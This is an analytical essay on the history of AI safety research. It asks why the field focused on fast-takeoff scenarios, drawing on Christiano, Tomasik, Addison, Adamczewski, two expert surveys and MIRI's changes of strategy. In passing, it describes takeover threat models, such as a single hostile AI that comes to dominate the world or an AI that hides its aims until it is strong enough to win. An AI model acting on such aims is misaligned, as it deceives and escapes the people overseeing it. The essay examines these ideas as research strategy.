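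Their essay also advised people to push the world toward a slow takeoff, for largely the same reason, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought it less clear that the community had weighed that advice properly. Researchers who had arrived at their focus by thinking about leverage should have noticed both pieces of advice. If the field acted on only one, its focus may have come from something other than leverage.

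Christiano used the leverage argument without sharing the forecast. Tomasik quotes an early statement by Christiano that AI was unlikely to reach superhuman levels through "rapid, discontinuous, and unanticipated developments". Yet in 2013 he worked with MIRI's researchers on how a system can have beliefs about its own beliefs, a problem that came out of the self-rewriting scenario. So someone could help with that research without expecting a jump, perhaps because they found the mathematics interesting or useful for something else. In 2016 Christiano made his own leverage argument for studying neural networks.

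In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued for gradual progress and wrote that he didn't feel he understood the other side. He thought the disagreement mattered for strategy. He imagined people carrying out their plans in a world that AI had already transformed, while others imagined a world much like that of 2018, except that somebody was about to gain a decisive advantage. It would be odd to describe the disagreement this way if everyone had been planning for fast takeoff purely as a hedge, so he seems to have met people who expected it.

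### Tomasik, Addison and the people who came later

Tomasik is the clearest case of someone who adopted the fast-takeoff view from others. He discovered Yudkowsky and Bostrom in 2006, and for a long time he leaned toward Yudkowsky's view because he respected Yudkowsky's opinions and "didn't ponder the details too closely". He adds that this view is also the more typical story of rebellious AI in science fiction. In early 2014 a friend objected that human-level minds would need a great deal of computing power, which would slow progress and make it hard for one team to keep AI to itself. Tomasik read more about AI and came to think that a soft takeoff was pretty likely.

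JP Addison, a software developer at the Centre for Effective Altruism, had mostly believed for years in a fast takeoff that would leave one project in control. In *What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world?* (2021), Addison attributed this picture to *Superintelligence*. The picture came with fairly clear instructions to get the leading AI companies worried about safety, so that they would listen to alignment researchers when the time came, and to solve alignment as rigorously as possible, because there would be only one try.

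Addison was now "at least half-persuaded" that takeoff would be slow and that many groups would have powerful AI, and was much less sure what to do. In that world, companies worth a trillion dollars might resist spending an extra 10 per cent on safety, and competition could push all of them to take risks. A rigorous solution to alignment seemed less necessary, and the best technical work seemed to be less like MIRI's theory and more about neural networks.

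Both the forecast explanation and the inheritance explanation predict that someone like Addison would rethink. The leverage explanation fits less well, since a person who had chosen to focus on fast takeoff because it was neglected would have had little reason to change plans when half-persuaded of the alternative. A 50 per cent chance of fast takeoff is far more than the leverage argument requires. Addison asked what would help in the more likely world.

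Byrnes replied that alignment research was a top priority whether takeoff was fast or slow. He said it would help in either case to reduce the "alignment tax", the extra time and resources needed to make an AI safe. A low tax would help a careful project win the race in a fast takeoff, and would make it easier to persuade companies to accept safety measures in a slow one. Companies might all agree to train their models for 1 per cent longer, but probably not to use a hundred times as much computing power and then test for three years.

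It is often reasonable to inherit a view, since nobody can check everything, but a hundred people who hold a view because they read the same book have only one book's worth of evidence for it. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of AI safety, says that speculative arguments from the twentieth century profoundly influenced later thinkers. One of these was Good's argument about an intelligence explosion. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* defined MIRI's purpose as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from such an explosion, so a staff member who stopped believing in it would also have had to question the institute's purpose. According to 80,000 Hours' *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, the arguments for working on AI had moved millions of dollars and prompted many people to change careers. Garfinkel supported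 the field's growth but thought the classic versions of these arguments had received too little scrutiny, given their influence.

### Adamczewski's three attitudes and a fourth

By 2019 people were giving several reasons for working on AI, and it was often unclear which of them had persuaded anyone. Adamczewski tried to sort out these reasons in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019). He worked on the question at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed.

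He found that *Superintelligence* relied on a jump in capability for three of its main claims. The first was that a single AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which required it to be far ahead of every other AI. The second was that people could not solve alignment by trial and error, which required that they have no weaker systems to learn from. The third was that an AI could hide its aims until it was strong enough to win, which required that no earlier, clumsier AI had been caught trying. Christiano and Grace had since dropped the assumption of a jump but kept the concern about alignment. Others worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that would erode human values.

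Adamczewski then described three attitudes that someone concerned about the long-term future might have:

- They think a jump is probable, and would reconsider working on AI if they stopped thinking so.
- They work on AI for reasons that don't involve a jump.
- They work on AI because a jump is possible, but its exact probability hardly matters to them, because they see no other plausible way to affect the long-term future.

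One reader thought the list left out a common attitude. The reader had the impression that "a large portion" of the people whose main reason is the possibility of a jump think it less than 50 per cent likely, perhaps much less, but still worth preparing for. Such people, as the reader described them, would switch to another cause if a jump came to seem much less likely, unlike people with the last attitude on the list. The reader didn't know the community well enough to say how large the portion was.

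This fourth attitude mixes forecast and leverage, and the example of the researcher who leaves below 5 per cent shows why such mixtures are hard to detect. Asking whether people believed in fast takeoff is also too crude, because someone who gave it a 20 per cent chance could truthfully deny expecting it and still have built a career on it.

Adamczewski was asking why people worked on AI at all, which isn't the same as why they prepared for one kind of takeoff. Another reader was motivated most by the idea that AI would have a huge impact and that it was worth trying to make the impact good. A person could join the field for that reason and then spend years on self-rewriting agents because those were the problems available.

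### What two surveys found

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of four groups of people, conducted between November 2012 and May 2013. The survey asked them to suppose that AI could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and then to estimate how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within 30 years. Of the 549 people asked, 170 replied.

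| Group | Replies | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% |

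A fast takeoff would take minutes to months, well under two years, so on these answers it would be even less likely. Those keenest on general AI gave the highest figures and made up 42 per cent of the sample, which raises the overall medians. The mean for two years was 19 per cent, nearly double the median, so a minority must have thought a rapid transition quite likely.

Few of these people worked on AI safety, so the survey is weak evidence about safety researchers' motives. But Bostrom and Müller told the respondents that Bostrom would use their answers in *Superintelligence*, so he knew that most experts thought a takeoff within two years unlikely. His book's attention to rapid takeoffs was therefore not based on what most experts expected.

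The other survey did include safety researchers. In August 2020, for *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) wrote to 135 people, mostly at leading safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. Respondents were asked to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its future, and to estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause. In one of these, called "Superintelligence", a single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.

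The median answer was between 10 and 12.5 per cent for each of the five scenarios and 20 per cent for "other scenarios". Opinions differed widely. The middle half of the answers for "Superintelligence" ran from 5 to 20 per cent, and for every scenario at least one person said 70 per cent or more. Respondents' median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

These figures limit how likely most respondents could have thought a fast takeoff was, though they aren't direct estimates of it. A respondent who gives an AI catastrophe a 20 per cent chance, and attributes an eighth of that to the "Superintelligence" scenario, gives a catastrophe of that kind a 2.5 per cent chance. If she thinks half of all fast takeoffs would end in catastrophe, she must give a fast takeoff about a 5 per cent chance. To think one more likely than not, she would have to believe that about 19 in 20 would avoid catastrophe.

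By 2020, the typical safety researcher probably didn't expect the classic scenario. Sixty-nine per cent of respondents said they had lowered their estimate of its likelihood since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues warn that some may have done so only because other scenarios had come to seem likelier, and that people may misremember their old estimates. Still, respondents were describing changes in their own views, so the arrival of newcomers with different views can't explain these answers.

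Researchers' attention had shifted less than their beliefs. Clarke and colleagues noted that the "Superintelligence" scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others, and that nearly all the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. Leverage could explain this gap, but so could a focus inherited from earlier work. Respondents were not asked what they were working on or why, so the survey results can't separate the two explanations.

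Who chose to answer may have skewed both surveys. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* notes that people who thought the whole subject silly may not have replied to the earlier one. If so, AI experts in 2013 were even less inclined to expect a quick takeoff than the medians suggest.

### Why MIRI changed strategy

MIRI is the best case for checking whether a changed forecast led to changed behaviour, because it was most closely associated with the fast scenario and has changed strategy several times. It has never given a slower takeoff than it expected as a reason for those changes.

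In December 2020 Soares wrote that the confidential research begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans and writing up its views. In 2023 it made policy and public communication its priorities, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI.

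MIRI says it made that decision because it had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time and had gained some hope in politics. Ordinary people and policymakers had responded to warnings about extinction more sensibly than it expected. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* was the magazine's most-read page for a week, and a meeting at the US Senate opened with a question about each guest's probability of doom. By the end of the next year, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier AI research.

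In its old scenario, the institute had thought the missing ingredient was a new insight. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of the staff more than they expected, and made it seem more plausible that people could build a world-destroying AI with few or no further advances in algorithms. In a poll of most of the institute's researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate was that general AI was nine years away.

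MIRI's revised view of how AI would arrive made it more worried. It did not conclude that gradual progress would leave time to learn from weaker systems. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed with the new priorities. She thought research was still MIRI's greater strength, and wanted more experiments and more technical work on safety standards that governments and companies could use. Her proposals were closer to what someone who had changed their mind about takeoff might have suggested.

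The new plan is still a large change from the early years. In 2006 Yudkowsky preferred plans that one small group could carry out, whereas MIRI now wants an agreement among the world's major governments. ChatGPT made such an agreement look possible because it was a weaker system that alarmed people before a dangerous one existed. Gradual progress therefore helped MIRI politically, even though its forecast of what happens after AI reaches human level may not have changed.

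### What the focus cost

The focus occupied few people by later standards. In 2016 MIRI had about six researchers, a minority of the technical field, though its share had been much larger a few years before. Its spending grew later, to between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, or roughly $29 million to $36 million in total (MIRI, 2024). Much of the research from those years was confidential, so outsiders can't judge what the money bought.

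Which other work started late matters more, but research that turned out to suit language models began surprisingly early. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people about 900 times which of two short clips looked better. In September 2019, seven months after GPT-2 was announced, OpenAI researchers used the same approach to adjust the model's writing. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with a later version of the method. Safety researchers at the two companies did this early work while MIRI was looking for new foundations.

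Work on AI governance also began before language models were impressive. GovAI, which Allan Dafoe started at Oxford in 2018, studied how states, companies, investors and campaign groups might govern AI. It paid particular attention to radical scenarios, whose problems it expected to differ in many ways from those usually debated about near-term AI. MIRI turned to policy much later. Until 2023 it spent most of its time on research and on persuading technical people.

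The clearest delay was in evaluation, or testing models for dangerous abilities. GPT-3 appeared in 2020, but the team that became METR did not form until 2022, and it tested GPT-4 shortly before that model's release in March 2023. Britain's AI Security Institute dates from November 2023. In the basement scenario, testers would have had nothing to do, because nobody outside would have seen the system until it was too late.

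Without the focus on fast takeoff, the evaluation team would probably not have appeared much sooner. It developed inside an organisation that Christiano, the leading advocate of gradual progress, had founded in 2021, and even he had no evaluation team before 2022. Testers also needed access to models that companies controlled, and before GPT-3 there was little dangerous ability to test for.

How different would the field have looked if it had divided its work by probability? Suppose it has 100 researchers, and extra work on either case loses value in proportion to the total already done, as in Cotton-Barratt's model. If *p* is the probability of a fast takeoff and *F* is the number of researchers who would join later in a gradual one, the best number to put on fast takeoff is

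*p* × (100 + *F*), up to a maximum of 100

because at that point one more researcher is worth the same in both cases.

| Probability of fast takeoff | No later help | 100 join later | 400 join later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| 20% | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| 10% | 10 | 20 | 50 |

The first column of results shows how a field of 100 people would divide its work if it went by forecasts alone. A field that thought a fast takeoff more likely than not would still have put 40 people on the gradual case, and one that gave a fast takeoff a 20 per cent chance would have put 80 on it. So a forecast can explain why one researcher spent her whole career on fast takeoff, but not why nearly everyone around her did too. To all make that choice, people must have expected a great deal of later help, or chosen their work without much thought about what others were doing.

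A field that had planned for gradual takeoff would still have needed to guess what kind of AI was coming, and the available guesses were poor. When Müller and Bostrom asked their experts which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, 48 per cent chose cognitive science, 40 per cent neural networks, 37 per cent faster hardware, 36 per cent large data sets, and a third methods that nobody yet knew about. Hanson expected gradual change to come from copied brains. Tomasik had given up on hard takeoff in 2014, but in an essay he last updated in 2019 he still doubted that scaling up deep reinforcement learning would give machines common sense or the ability to plan. Researchers who followed any of these forecasts would have been poorly prepared for GPT-3.

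More people might have worked on laws, institutions and ways to track progress, which depend less on the design of the AI. Tomasik thought that if a few developers of a seed AI would decide everything, altruists should try to influence them, but if society as a whole would shape AI, governance and people without technical training would matter much more. The forum essay *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* cautions that AI that is capable but not yet superhuman may change the world so much that early policy work is irrelevant by the time it matters, and that particular organisations may not survive.

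People can carry their experience into new institutions, however. Jade Leung, one of GovAI's early researchers, later became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute. If the field had taken gradual takeoff more seriously in 2014, it would have had more people like her ready in 2023, when governments suddenly wanted them. It could have started training them without knowing anything about language models.
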